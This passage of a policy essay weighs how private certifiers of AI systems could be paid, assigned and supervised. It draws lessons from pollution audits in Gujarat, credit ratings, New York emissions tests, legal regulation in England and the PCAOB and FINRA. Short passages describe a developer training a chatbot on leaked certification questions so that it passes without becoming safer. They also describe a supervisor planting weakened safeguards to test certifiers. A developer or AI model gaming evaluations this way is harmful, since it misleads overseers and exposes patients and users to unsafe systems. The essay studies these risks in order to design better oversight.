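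This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because nobody assigned the auditors at random or repeated their inspections. A factory with fewer reported violations may have had fewer violations. A factory that has been through several audits may have improved, which would also make returning auditors look lenient. Still, the finding on payment agrees with the results from Gujarat, in a setting where inspectors rely more on judgement.

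The finding on returning auditors is hard to apply to complicated products, because an inspector who has to learn a company's systems from scratch every year will miss things that a familiar one would catch. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors may need assignments of more than a year where learning the client's business is expensive. One compromise would be to keep the same auditing firm but change the individual auditors, since Short and colleagues looked at individuals who returned.

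### A public board for credit ratings

The US Senate voted for assigned inspectors in 2010, while writing the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Senator Al Franken's amendment dealt with structured finance products, which are securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages. International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters* reports that the amendment passed 64 to 35 over the objection of Christopher Dodd, the bill's author, who thought the amendment needed more study.

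The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) paper *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) includes the full text of an amendment under which the SEC would have set up a self-regulatory organisation called the Credit Rating Agency Board. Investors would have held most of the seats, and issuers, rating agencies and independent members would have had at least one each. An issuer that wanted a first rating would have had to ask the board, which would have picked an agency by lottery, rotation or some other method that ignored the issuer's preference. The board would have evaluated the agencies every year and could have given more work to those with better records.

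The amendment would have removed the issuer's choice of agency for the first rating only. The issuer would still have paid for that rating, although the fee had to be reasonable. It could also have bought more ratings from agencies it chose, as long as it told the public which rating was the assigned one.

The Star Tribune reported at the time that Senate and House negotiators had replaced the amendment with a two-year study, and that Franken predicted "definite action" would follow. Under the final wording in the U.S. Code, the SEC shall create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", which left the SEC free to decide that no such system was necessary.

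According to the law firm Chapman and Cutler, the main recommendation in the SEC's December 2012 study was to hold a roundtable, which took place the following May. For its report *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the letters that the SEC had received. Slightly more of them opposed every alternative way of paying the agencies than supported Franken's proposal. The securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, argued that each alternative had its own conflicts of interest. S&P's president told the roundtable that assignment could be costly and slow, according to Carrier Management (2013).

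Some critics of the rating agencies opposed the plan too. Representative Scott Garrett blamed the crisis partly on laws that required investors to rely on ratings, and warned that assigning an agency would amount to a "tacit endorsement" by the government. Republican leaders of House oversight wanted the SEC to finish removing ratings from federal rules first (Hamilton, 2013). An analyst quoted in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Overhaul iffy for credit-rating agencies* (2013) said there was too little support in Washington "to blow up the business model".

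The SEC never created the board. Kane (2020), an SEC official, described a registration system that favoured no particular business model and relied on disclosure, internal controls and competition between agencies.

SIFMA was right that assignment would not remove every conflict, and a board dominated by investors might well have been biased towards existing holdings, as described above. But the size of the conflicts matters as well as their number, and nobody ran a trial to compare them. Garrett's objection is harder to answer where people distrust the state, because an inspector chosen by a public board can look like a government inspector. The amendment would have required every assigned rating to carry a notice that the government had not approved it, but it is impossible to know whether investors would have heeded it.

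### Does reputation keep certifiers honest?

Rating agencies have long answered these worries by pointing to their reputations. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out the argument that an agency's business depends so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee is worth risking it.

The argument depends on clients leaving a certifier that is caught passing a bad product. Suppose Larkfield's certifier has twenty clients, each worth $15 million, and would lose them all. It stands to lose $300 million, far more than the $110 million needed to make strictness pay. But the clients want to pass, so they will leave only if the certifier's certificate no longer helps them with customers, investors or the law. If the law requires a certificate and accepts one from any licensed certifier, a reputation for leniency may even attract business.

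Plants in Gujarat seem to have shopped around for favourable reports, but Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. Reputation may also explain why S&P's ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest, since an agency that wants to protect its reputation has a reason to give generous ratings only to clients whose business justifies the risk.

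Employees may care more about this year's bonus than about a reputation that can last their firm for decades. At the 2013 roundtable, Franken read out an email in which an S&P official hoped that everyone would be rich and retired before the "house of cards" fell. The damage to the firms was also limited. In 2011, after the crisis, the SEC estimated that the three largest agencies still accounted for about 94 per cent of outstanding ratings on structured finance products. Issuers had not replaced the agencies, although the figure is weak evidence about new business because many of those ratings dated from before the crisis.

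Reputation probably restrains certifiers when customers can see failures quickly and can go elsewhere, but it is a poor substitute for back-checks when failures are rare or take years to appear. More rival certifiers would not necessarily help, since they also give a company more to choose from.

### From pollution readings to AI risk

The Gujarat back-checks worked because two people measuring the same chimney in the same way could expect similar results. Some AI tests can be repeated like this. For example, a second tester could count the emergencies that Larkfield's chatbot misses, provided Larkfield has kept the version that the certifier tested.

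Even then, one mismatch would be weak evidence that the certifier lied. A bad chatbot can get through 200 test cases by luck, so an honest certifier could pass it before a larger back-check finds the problem. In Gujarat, the researchers could compare hundreds of readings and see them bunch just below the limit. A supervisor of advanced AI would be much less likely to spot such a pattern, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and each releases few of them.

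For the most serious risks, such as Hadfield and Clark's example of biological weapons, there may be no measurement for a second inspector to repeat, and two honest experts could disagree about whether a model is safe enough. If a supervisor paid certifiers for how closely they matched a second opinion, as Gujarat paid auditors for matching the back-checks, certifiers would be encouraged to guess what the second expert would say. A certifier that found an unusual danger might lose money by reporting it.

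The evidence that payment affects inspectors comes from pollution readings, default forecasts and inspections of working conditions, so payment would probably affect AI certifiers too. But the evidence for a remedy comes from only one experiment, in which pollution could be measured, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. An AI regulator could copy assignment and a fixed fee fairly directly, because neither requires anyone to know the true level of risk. Back-checks and pay for accuracy are harder to copy, and without them an assigned certifier with a guaranteed fee has little financial reason to work hard.

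A supervisor could still check parts of the work. It could repeat the tests that produce numbers and read the records to confirm that the certifier ran the others. It could also borrow an idea from economic theory, mentioned by Duflo and colleagues, that an employer secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. An AI supervisor might ask a developer to weaken a model's safeguards before an inspection, without telling the certifier. The supervisor would then know the right answer, which isn't the case for ordinary judgements about AI risk. However, this would only test for weaknesses that somebody already knows how to plant.

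## Does competition between certifiers raise standards or lower them?

Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) expect competition to improve AI testing. At Fathom's February 2026 workshop in Paris, panellists complained that typical evaluations try a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge hundreds of turns into a conversation. Fathom argues that IVOs competing for business would drive "a race to the top on evaluations". In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, the 2019 version of their proposal, Clark and Hadfield describe how safety researchers could leave AI companies and found start-ups that sell oversight. Each start-up would have a reason to expose rivals that cheated, and government could compare the results of several.

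The opposing prediction is that certifiers will compete by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that without strong public supervision, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards. Their scheme also leaves less room for a race to the top than Fathom's phrase suggests. The licence fixes the required quality, so a regulator that invents a test that finds more faults gains little from its customers unless the government raises the standard or rewards the invention another way. Clark and Hadfield suggest one such reward, a period of exclusive access to part of the market.

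### Who would choose the harder test?

Larkfield might choose a test with 5,000 emergencies over one with 200 if hospitals refused to recommend chatbots that had passed only the easier test, or if insurers charged more to cover them. But if hospitals and insurers can't tell the certificates apart, the thorough certifier will lose business until it copies its rival. The licensing agency could prevent this by closing certifiers that pass dangerous chatbots, if it learns of them and is willing to act.

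Competition can weaken a standard even when every certifier is honest. A faulty chatbot with a 13 per cent chance of passing one 200-case test has much better odds over several. If Larkfield can take it to five certifiers, each with its own 200 cases, and keep quiet about the failures, the chance that at least one of them passes it is

1 − 0.866⁵ ≈ 0.51

The bad chatbot now has a 50% chance of reaching patients, although nobody has lied or lowered a pass mark. An agency could prevent this by requiring certifiers to report every failed test.

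### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

Politicians have often proposed improving credit ratings by increasing competition between rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air, water, road and pipeline transport. This let Becker and Milbourn compare industries where competition had grown a lot with others where it had hardly changed.

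Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had gained market share. A 14-percentage-point rise in that share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after adjusting for differences between companies and changes in their finances. For individual bonds, the figure was about one in seventeen.

The ratings also became less informative. In one of the paper's tests, where Fitch's share was low, companies with a "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with the safer "investment grade" rating. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. This is a more serious problem than generous ratings, because investors could correct for ratings that were all one step too high but cannot recover information the ratings no longer contain.

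Issuers' shopping for the most lenient agency is a poor explanation here, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects to dominate its market for decades has large future profits to protect, and a new rival reduces those profits.

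Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else could have driven both its growth and the weaker ratings. Becker and Milbourn checked whether default had become harder to predict in those industries, and found that companies' accounts predicted it as well there as elsewhere. Bae, Kang and Wang later re-examined the link between Fitch's share and ratings in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), so the original finding should not be the only evidence for the argument.

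Research on government bonds also suggests that the effect of competition depends on the rival. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Stronger regulatory pressure on the agencies weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

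Competition seems to have helped in some related markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that ratings of insurance companies improved after S&P challenged the only existing rater. They also cite a study that found benefits from competition among equity analysts, who forecast companies' results and recommend shares. Analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice, and their forecasts soon prove right or wrong. Bond ratings, by contrast, are paid for by the issuers, and a bond may not mature for ten or twenty years.

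AI certifiers could resemble either group. If hospitals bought the tests of Larkfield's chatbot and counted the emergencies the chatbot missed, rival certifiers would have a reason to be accurate. A developer buying a judgement about a rare catastrophe is closer to a company buying a rating for its twenty-year bond.

### Emissions tests in New York

Most drivers who take a car for an emissions test want it to pass, even if it pollutes too much. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State, most of them private repair shops that the state licenses to inspect cars. Where the state restricts the price of a test, garages that cannot attract customers by charging less can still do so by being lenient, and a loyal customer may bring in years of repair work.

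Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Leniency rose with each added competitor up to the sixth, though by less each time. Facilities loosened their standards less when their customers were unlikely to leave. New facilities responded to competition with more leniency than established ones, which is worrying for AI because every IVO will begin as a new business in search of clients.

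Bennett and colleagues did not retest the cars, but a high pass rate probably reflects leniency rather than cleaner cars. For cars built before 1996, mechanics measured the exhaust at the tailpipe, and a dishonest mechanic could substitute a cleaner car. From 2004, the state tested newer cars by reading their built-in diagnostic computers. Competition increased leniency most for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, and there is no obvious reason why differences in pollution would follow that pattern.

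An AI regulator could use the same distinction to decide where to allow competition. Competition is less dangerous when a test leaves little to the certifier's discretion, for example if the testing software sends the results straight to the supervisor. It is riskier when a certifier can choose the questions, repeat a test until the model passes or decide which failures count.

States can also have vehicles inspected without relying on competing private firms. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 states that licensed several private firms, 11 that used state-run facilities, one that used both, and one that licensed a private monopoly. A monopoly cannot lose customers to a more lenient rival, but it also has less reason to cut prices or improve its methods.

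### Paying private regulators to be vigilant

Government might offset the pull towards leniency by paying private regulators itself. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue that rewarding regulators for catching unsafe companies would fail. They base this on a mathematical model of a regulatory market with 50 regulators and 50 AI companies.

Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. A careful regulator makes 1 unit less profit than a lax one. In the paper's main example, a careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while a lax one never does. The companies see which kind of regulator they face, then decide whether to take precautions as they race to release a product. Precautions slow a company down, but skipping them risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains. If a regulator catches an unsafe company, that company has to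 slow down.

In the model, some companies always take precautions, some never do, and some do so only under a careful regulator. Regulators and companies copy peers who earn more and occasionally try something new, rather than working out the best strategy in advance, which is why the model is called an evolutionary game.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for government to pay the regulators. Under a "bounty", a regulator receives money only when it catches an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant" incentive, every regulator receives the money, but government takes it back from any regulator that missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, their formulas give regulators these profits:

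| How companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because it covers companies that a careful regulator can deter. These companies behave well when the regulator is careful, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the unit it spent on better tests. A larger bounty would not help, since there would still be nobody to catch. Regulators therefore learn to be lax, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

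Under the vigilant incentive, the careful regulator keeps its payment as long as its companies behave, and ends up 0.2 units ahead. The lax regulator loses the payment because its companies cut corners. Careful regulation is more profitable in this situation if the payment exceeds the extra cost of care, which is 1 unit here.

The improvement is incomplete even in the model. If companies start behaving safely whoever regulates them, as in the top row, a lax regulator earns 1.2 units and a careful one only 0.2. Regulators then become lax, which allows unsafe companies to return.

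Bova and colleagues add that some schemes are effectively bounties. A regulator whose trust score rose with the number of violations it reported would gain by exaggerating them and would get little credit for deterring them. The accuracy bonus in the Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by paying auditors for matching a repeat measurement, whether the reading was high or low.

The vigilant incentive depends on government discovering the failures that regulators miss, and the model assumes that it always does. Suppose it discovers only a share, *q*. By the same arithmetic as for Larkfield's certifier, being careful then pays only if

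*q* × payment > 1

If government notices 5 per cent of failures, the payment has to exceed 20 units. A payment of 1.2 units works only if government notices more than 83 per cent of them. Bova and colleagues accept that government would have to understand the latest AI systems and monitor companies independently.

The model also leaves out companies shopping for a lenient regulator, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose. Yet it assumes that companies can tell a careful regulator from a lax one, which is what they would need to know to pick the lax one. Its result is therefore better evidence about how to pay assigned regulators than about how an open market would behave.

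Bova and colleagues still prefer a regulatory market to a government inspector, even though in their model an inspector with the same detection rate did more to deter unsafe conduct where society wanted caution. The inspector also slowed companies down where the risks were too low to justify it, whereas private regulators stopped investing in careful tests there because the tests were unprofitable. The market's advantage in the model is that it avoids this unnecessary slowdown. That is a weak argument for using it against catastrophic risks, unless private regulators would also be much more skilled than the state's.

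### Legal services in England and Wales

Clark and Hadfield chose legal services in England and Wales as a promising real example of their scheme. Lawyers there once regulated themselves through their professional bodies. In 2001 the Office of Fair Trading found that some of their rules harmed competition and consumers. The Legal Services Act 2007 then created the Legal Services Board (LSB), a government-appointed body that supervises regulators instead of lawyers. The front-line regulators license lawyers, make rules for them and charge them fees. One regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), separated from the Law Society, which represents solicitors.

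The regulators hardly compete, although the system is close to a regulatory market on paper. Clark and Hadfield counted nine regulators that could license individual lawyers, and each mainly served a particular profession, such as solicitors, barristers or chartered accountants. A solicitor who disliked the SRA would have to requalify to join another profession's regulator. Businesses with their own licences could switch more easily, but made up only about 10 per cent of the market. Clark and Hadfield conclude that competition between regulators was "very limited in practice" and had produced little innovation in regulation. Competition between lawyers increased, and new kinds of provider won about a third of the market within three to six years.

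The SRA's recent failures show how hard it is for a public supervisor to correct a regulator it cannot easily replace, but not whether rival regulators become stricter or more lenient.

Axiom Ince was a law firm that grew quickly by taking over others. Its owner held several of its compliance roles, according to the Legal Services Board (LSB) in *LSB orders SRA actions after £60m client money loss at Axiom Ince*. When the firm stopped trading in October 2023, about £60 million of its clients' money was missing and some 1,400 people lost their jobs. The LSB commissioned a review from a Northern Ireland law firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) does not regulate. The reviewers concluded that the SRA had not acted "adequately, effectively and efficiently" or taken all the steps it should have, according to the LSB's *Enforcement action begun against SRA following Axiom Ince review*.

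The LSB issued binding directions to the SRA seven months after it published the review, according to Legal Futures' *LSB lays out actions for SRA to avoid another Axiom Ince*, and 19 months after the firm had closed. Before it could issue them, it had to consult the Lord Chancellor, the competition authority, a consumer panel and the head of the judiciary.

In March 2026, the Legal Services Board (LSB) publicly censured the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) for failing to protect consumers affected by the collapse of SSB Group, a Sheffield law firm (*Solicitors' regulator censured over failures to protect SSB Law consumers*, 2026). The LSB also set performance targets. In *LSB Directions and improving our regulatory approach*, the SRA acknowledges seven areas for improvement after SSB, including some problems already identified after Axiom Ince.

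A third firm, PM Law, had collapsed a month before the censure. The Legal Services Board's *LSB intensifies action to improve SRA performance and protect consumers* puts the combined loss of client money at PM Law and Axiom Ince at about £100 million. Reviewers of the PM Law case found that the SRA had again made poor use of the information it held, struggled to investigate complex financial risks and failed to pass serious concerns to senior staff. It had known about some of these weaknesses since 2023. Another review, by the consultancy Berkeley Partnership, found that the SRA had largely met the commitments it made after Axiom Ince. But in September 2026 the LSB concluded that there was still too little evidence that consumers were better protected, and announced further targets.

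The LSB's stronger sanctions are awkward to use. It can fine the SRA up to 5 per cent of its regulatory income (Legal Services Board, 2026), but that income comes from the profession, so solicitors would probably bear the cost. It cannot choose the SRA's board. In extreme cases it can take over the SRA's functions or cancel its status as a regulator, but then somebody else would have to oversee solicitors.

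The LSB's own supervision has drawn criticism too. New Law Journal's *Super-regulator's 'light touch' criticised* (2026) quotes the Law Society's president, who complained that since 2022 the LSB had relied on regulators to report on themselves and had therefore formed a positive view of the SRA while major failures were under way. The Law Society represents the solicitors whom the SRA regulates, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the LSB later demanded more frequent independent checks, which suggests that the criticism had some merit.

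Ministers are planning a comprehensive review of legal services regulation. Rose (2026) reports in *Mixed response to government review of legal services regulation* that barristers' representatives have already opposed a single regulator. Merging the regulators would remove even the limited choice that exists now and leave the LSB, or its successor, with no alternative regulator to turn to.

The threat of cancellation would have been more believable if rivals had been ready to take over the SRA's work. But if law firms could switch regulators freely, a firm misusing its clients' money could look for the one least likely to notice. For AI, a licensing agency could keep several certifiers in business and assign companies to them itself. It could then move companies away from a bad certifier without letting them shop for a lenient one. The remaining certifiers would need enough spare staff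 to take on the extra work, and somebody would have to pay those staff while they were idle.

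## Has public supervision of private watchdogs worked in finance?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises two American watchdogs, much as the Legal Services Board supervises the solicitors' regulator in England. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the private firms that audit listed companies. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for stockbrokers and can bar them from the industry. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members, while brokerage firms elect part of FINRA's board.

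### How the PCAOB checks auditors

Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, both clients of the auditor Arthur Andersen. Until then, audit firms had mostly reviewed one another. Only two of the board's five members may be accountants, so the profession cannot hold a majority. The SEC also approves the board's rules and budget. The chain of checking runs:

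SEC → PCAOB → audit firm → listed company → investors

Companies still pay their auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did, although a committee of independent directors must now appoint the auditor. The Act left that conflict of interest in place and added inspections to counter it.

PCAOB inspectors visit audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, explains in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) that a firm receives a draft report after an inspection and has 30 days to object. The board can then change the findings, and the firm can ask the SEC to review any that remain before the board publishes them.

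According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors selected 64 of Deloitte's audits, 48 of them mainly because they looked risky, 12 at random and four to study particular topics. They read part of each file and asked whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. Audits that lacked it were listed in Part I.A of the report, which is public. Criticisms of the firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

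The back-checkers in Gujarat measured the pollution again, but PCAOB inspectors have no direct access to the company's managers or books. They work only from the auditor's files and the company's public statements, so they can judge whether the auditor did the work but often cannot tell whether the accounts are right.

### Did inspections improve audits?

When a company announces unexpectedly high profits, its share price should rise more if investors believe the figure. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used this to test the PCAOB's effect. Inspections reached different auditors at different times, and companies' financial years end in different months, so the paper could compare companies already under the new system with companies still outside it. Once public oversight applied, investors reacted more strongly to earnings news and traded more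 when annual reports came out.

This is evidence that investors trusted the accounts more, but not that the accounts were more accurate.

Evidence about the audits themselves comes from abroad. Some governments have barred the PCAOB from inspecting auditors on their territory, even when those auditors' clients sell shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The inspectable auditors more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated reported profits. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began, and the difference appeared even in countries with their own audit regulator.

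Governments chose whether to admit the inspectors, so other differences between countries could explain part of this result. More warnings could also mean more false alarms, but it would be odd for false alarms to come with less manipulation of profits. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) found that a first inspection also improved a foreign auditor's work for clients with no US listing, whose audits the PCAOB does not oversee. That suggests the auditors changed their general methods, rather than taking more care only with audits that might be inspected.

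### Why the latest results are hard to read

The share of inspected audits listed in Part I.A is the PCAOB's best-known figure. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms. The first four, known as the Big Four, audit companies worth about 80 per cent of the US stock market.

| Per cent of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
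|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21 | 14 | 5 |
| Ernst & Young | 37 | 28 | 5 |
| KPMG | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| PwC | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| BDO | 86 | 60 | 34 |
| Grant Thornton | 54 | 48 | 33 |

The inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so these rates do not represent all of a firm's audits. Random selections would give a fairer estimate, but there are few of them. None of Deloitte's 24 randomly chosen audits in 2024 and 2025 was deficient, but even if 12 per cent of all its audits were deficient, there would be about a 5 per cent chance (0.88²⁴) of finding none in a sample that size.

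The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20 to 8 per cent in a single year. Either the audits improved or the inspectors became more lenient. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer is sceptical. He calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14 to 17 per cent, and that a fall this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. However, the PCAOB warns that it examines a different mix of audits each year, and Kramer's calculation does not allow for this.

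Kramer's suspicion rests mostly on timing and politics. Under President Trump, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and cut its budget, and the House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish it. The 2025 reports on the Big Four were dated over a span of nine weeks, while the previous year's were all dated the same day. Firms may have used the extra time to persuade the board to drop findings. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both came from Ernst & Young, the Big Four firm with the steepest fall. Kramer has no evidence that either intervened on the firm's behalf, and he calls his explanation speculative.

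There is also some evidence against it. The PCAOB's acting chair reported falling deficiency rates in September 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). That was five months before the new chair took office. So at least part of the improvement is probably real, but outsiders cannot tell how much because the law keeps the draft reports confidential. A better test will be how many of the companies later have to correct their accounts. If these audits were as good as the figures imply, few should have to.

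Auditors can still do poor work where inspection is newer or less frequent. The PCAOB has so far inspected brokerage auditors only under an interim programme. Its inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

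### KPMG's advance notice

Inspection only works if the firm does not know which audits the inspectors will examine. In the mid-2010s, KPMG had unusually poor inspection results and hired several people from the PCAOB. One, who joined in 2015, brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Over the next two years, a PCAOB employee who was looking for a job at KPMG leaked more lists of planned inspections to a former colleague there.

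According to the SEC's 2019 order against KPMG, senior staff had colleagues review the audits on the lists and revise the working papers after the firm had signed its opinions, so that inspectors would find fewer faults. The practice ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner heard about a coming inspection and reported the leak inside the firm. KPMG then told the regulators and dismissed those involved. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018, and in 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on training exams.

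The case meets part of Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture. KPMG staff intended to influence the inspections and repeatedly acted to do so. But they deceived the PCAOB's leaders rather than winning them over, and the benefit went to one firm instead of the industry. The case better shows how a few employees, drawn by the prospect of a better-paid job, can undermine an honest inspector even when lobbying its board might fail.

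In AI, test questions could leak the way the inspection list did. If Larkfield obtained the certifier's 200 emergencies, it could train its chatbot to pass the test without making it any safer. AI companies and their evaluators recruit from the same small group of specialists, so the temptation to leak would probably be at least as strong as in finance. A ban on moving straight from the certifier to a company it has tested would help, but might also discourage good people from working for the certifier. Writing new questions shortly before each test would limit the value of any leak.

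### FINRA and brokers who offend again

FINRA grew out of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a private association founded in 1939. Almost any firm that trades securities for the public has to join FINRA. It examines its members and writes rules that the SEC can change or strike out. If its staff accuse a broker of misconduct, a FINRA panel hears the case and FINRA's own appeals council can review the result. The broker can then appeal to the SEC and after that to a federal court.

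Members' fees pay for most of FINRA's work. FINRA keeps fines separate from its operating budget and restricts how it spends them (FINRA, 2026), which reduces any temptation to fine firms to raise money.

FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used these records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* to follow every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, a category that includes settled customer complaints as well as findings by regulators and courts. At some large firms, more than 15 per cent did. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct.

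About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. So of every 100 offenders, roughly 72 were still advising a year later, assuming those who kept their jobs stayed in them. Those who moved tended to end up at firms that already employed more offenders.

This reflects poorly on FINRA's discipline, because FINRA had the records and the power to bar people, yet past offenders remained a predictable source of new harm. But the study cannot show how much misconduct would have occurred without FINRA, and some settled complaints may have been weak cases that firms paid to end. Advisers with a record may also attract closer attention, which would make repeat offences easier to spot. Since 2022, FINRA has been able to require firms with unusually many past offenders to set money aside, which makes hiring such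 people more expensive.

### How strict would an industry choose to be?

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) offers a theory of why a self-regulatory organisation might tolerate some misconduct. In the model, the organisation wants to make its members as well off as possible. It first chooses how often to investigate them, and customers and members then agree terms with that in mind.

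A simplified example shows why members would want few investigations. Suppose a broker makes $1,000 for a client, but can claim the trade made nothing and keep the money. If an investigator catches him, he has to return the $1,000 and pay a $1,000 fine. With a chance *p* of investigation, lying earns him on average

(1 − *p*) × $1,000 − *p* × $1,000 = $1,000 − $2,000*p*

An honest broker has to earn at least this much, or he would do better by lying.

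| Chance of investigation | Least the broker must earn | Left for the client |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $0 |
| 20% | $600 | $400 |
| 30% | $400 | $600 |
| 45% | $100 | $900 |

Competition between brokers does not lower their fees. If investigations are rare and a broker offers to work for $100, a sensible client will suspect he plans to steal the rest. Brokers therefore earn more when their own organisation investigates less. They would not want investigations to stop altogether, because a client who expects to get nothing will not invest.

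Now suppose the government would start its own investigations if the rate fell below 30 per cent. The organisation would choose 30 per cent to keep the government out. Clients might prefer 45 per cent, even after paying for the extra investigations, but they do not get to choose. If budget cuts meant the government would step in only below 20 per cent, the organisation could lower the rate to 20 per cent, and the broker's share would rise from $400 to $600. In the model, a government that never intervenes may still be making the organisation investigate more, but only up to the rate below which the government would step in.

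NASD, FINRA's predecessor, behaved much as the model would predict. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, showed that dealers on the Nasdaq market, which NASD owned, almost never quoted many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had enforced its rules inadequately and that dealers had undue influence over it. But in the model the government never has to step in, because the organisation anticipates intervention and acts to avoid it. In practice NASD let enforcement slip further than the SEC would accept, and outside researchers had to draw attention to the problem.

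The SEC's order required NASD to bring in many more people from outside the industry. FINRA now wants to undo part of this. Public governors are currently in the majority, but in November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber them by one or two seats, as Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports. Public governors would keep control of the audit committee, but not necessarily of the nominations and regulatory policy committees.

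FINRA notes that NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, ending the conflict of interest behind the 1996 case. It also argues that professional staff decide whom to prosecute and that more industry governors would bring more expertise. The sale resolves the Nasdaq conflict but not the problem DeMarzo and colleagues raise, because brokers can gain from light enforcement whether or not their association owns a stock market. However, public governors were in the majority while the advisers studied by Egan and colleagues were reoffending, so a public majority might remove an incentive to be lenient without making enforcement strict.

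### What the Constitution allows

American courts have limited both how far a private body can go in enforcing federal law and how independent a public board can be.

The PCAOB's case came first. Its inspectors had criticised a small Nevada accounting firm, which sued with a campaign group, the Free Enterprise Fund. The 2002 Act let the SEC remove PCAOB members only for good cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause too. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Court ruled 5–4 that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. Although the Act calls the PCAOB a private corporation, both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes.

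The Court left the PCAOB in place but struck down its members' protection from removal, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will. That made it easier for later commissions to replace the board after a change of president.

FINRA has faced the opposite complaint, that it is too private to have so much power. Alpine Securities, a brokerage, sued FINRA in 2022 after a FINRA panel found that the firm had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices. FINRA later started a fast-track procedure to expel Alpine, saying the firm had violated a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times.

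Alpine relied partly on the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars the government from handing its authority to a private body unless an accountable agency keeps the final say (Sidley, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2024). In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine would probably win on one point, and barred FINRA from expelling it before the SEC could review the decision. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the judges treated expulsion differently from other penalties because a later review could not undo the damage. By then the firm would have had to close its securities business.

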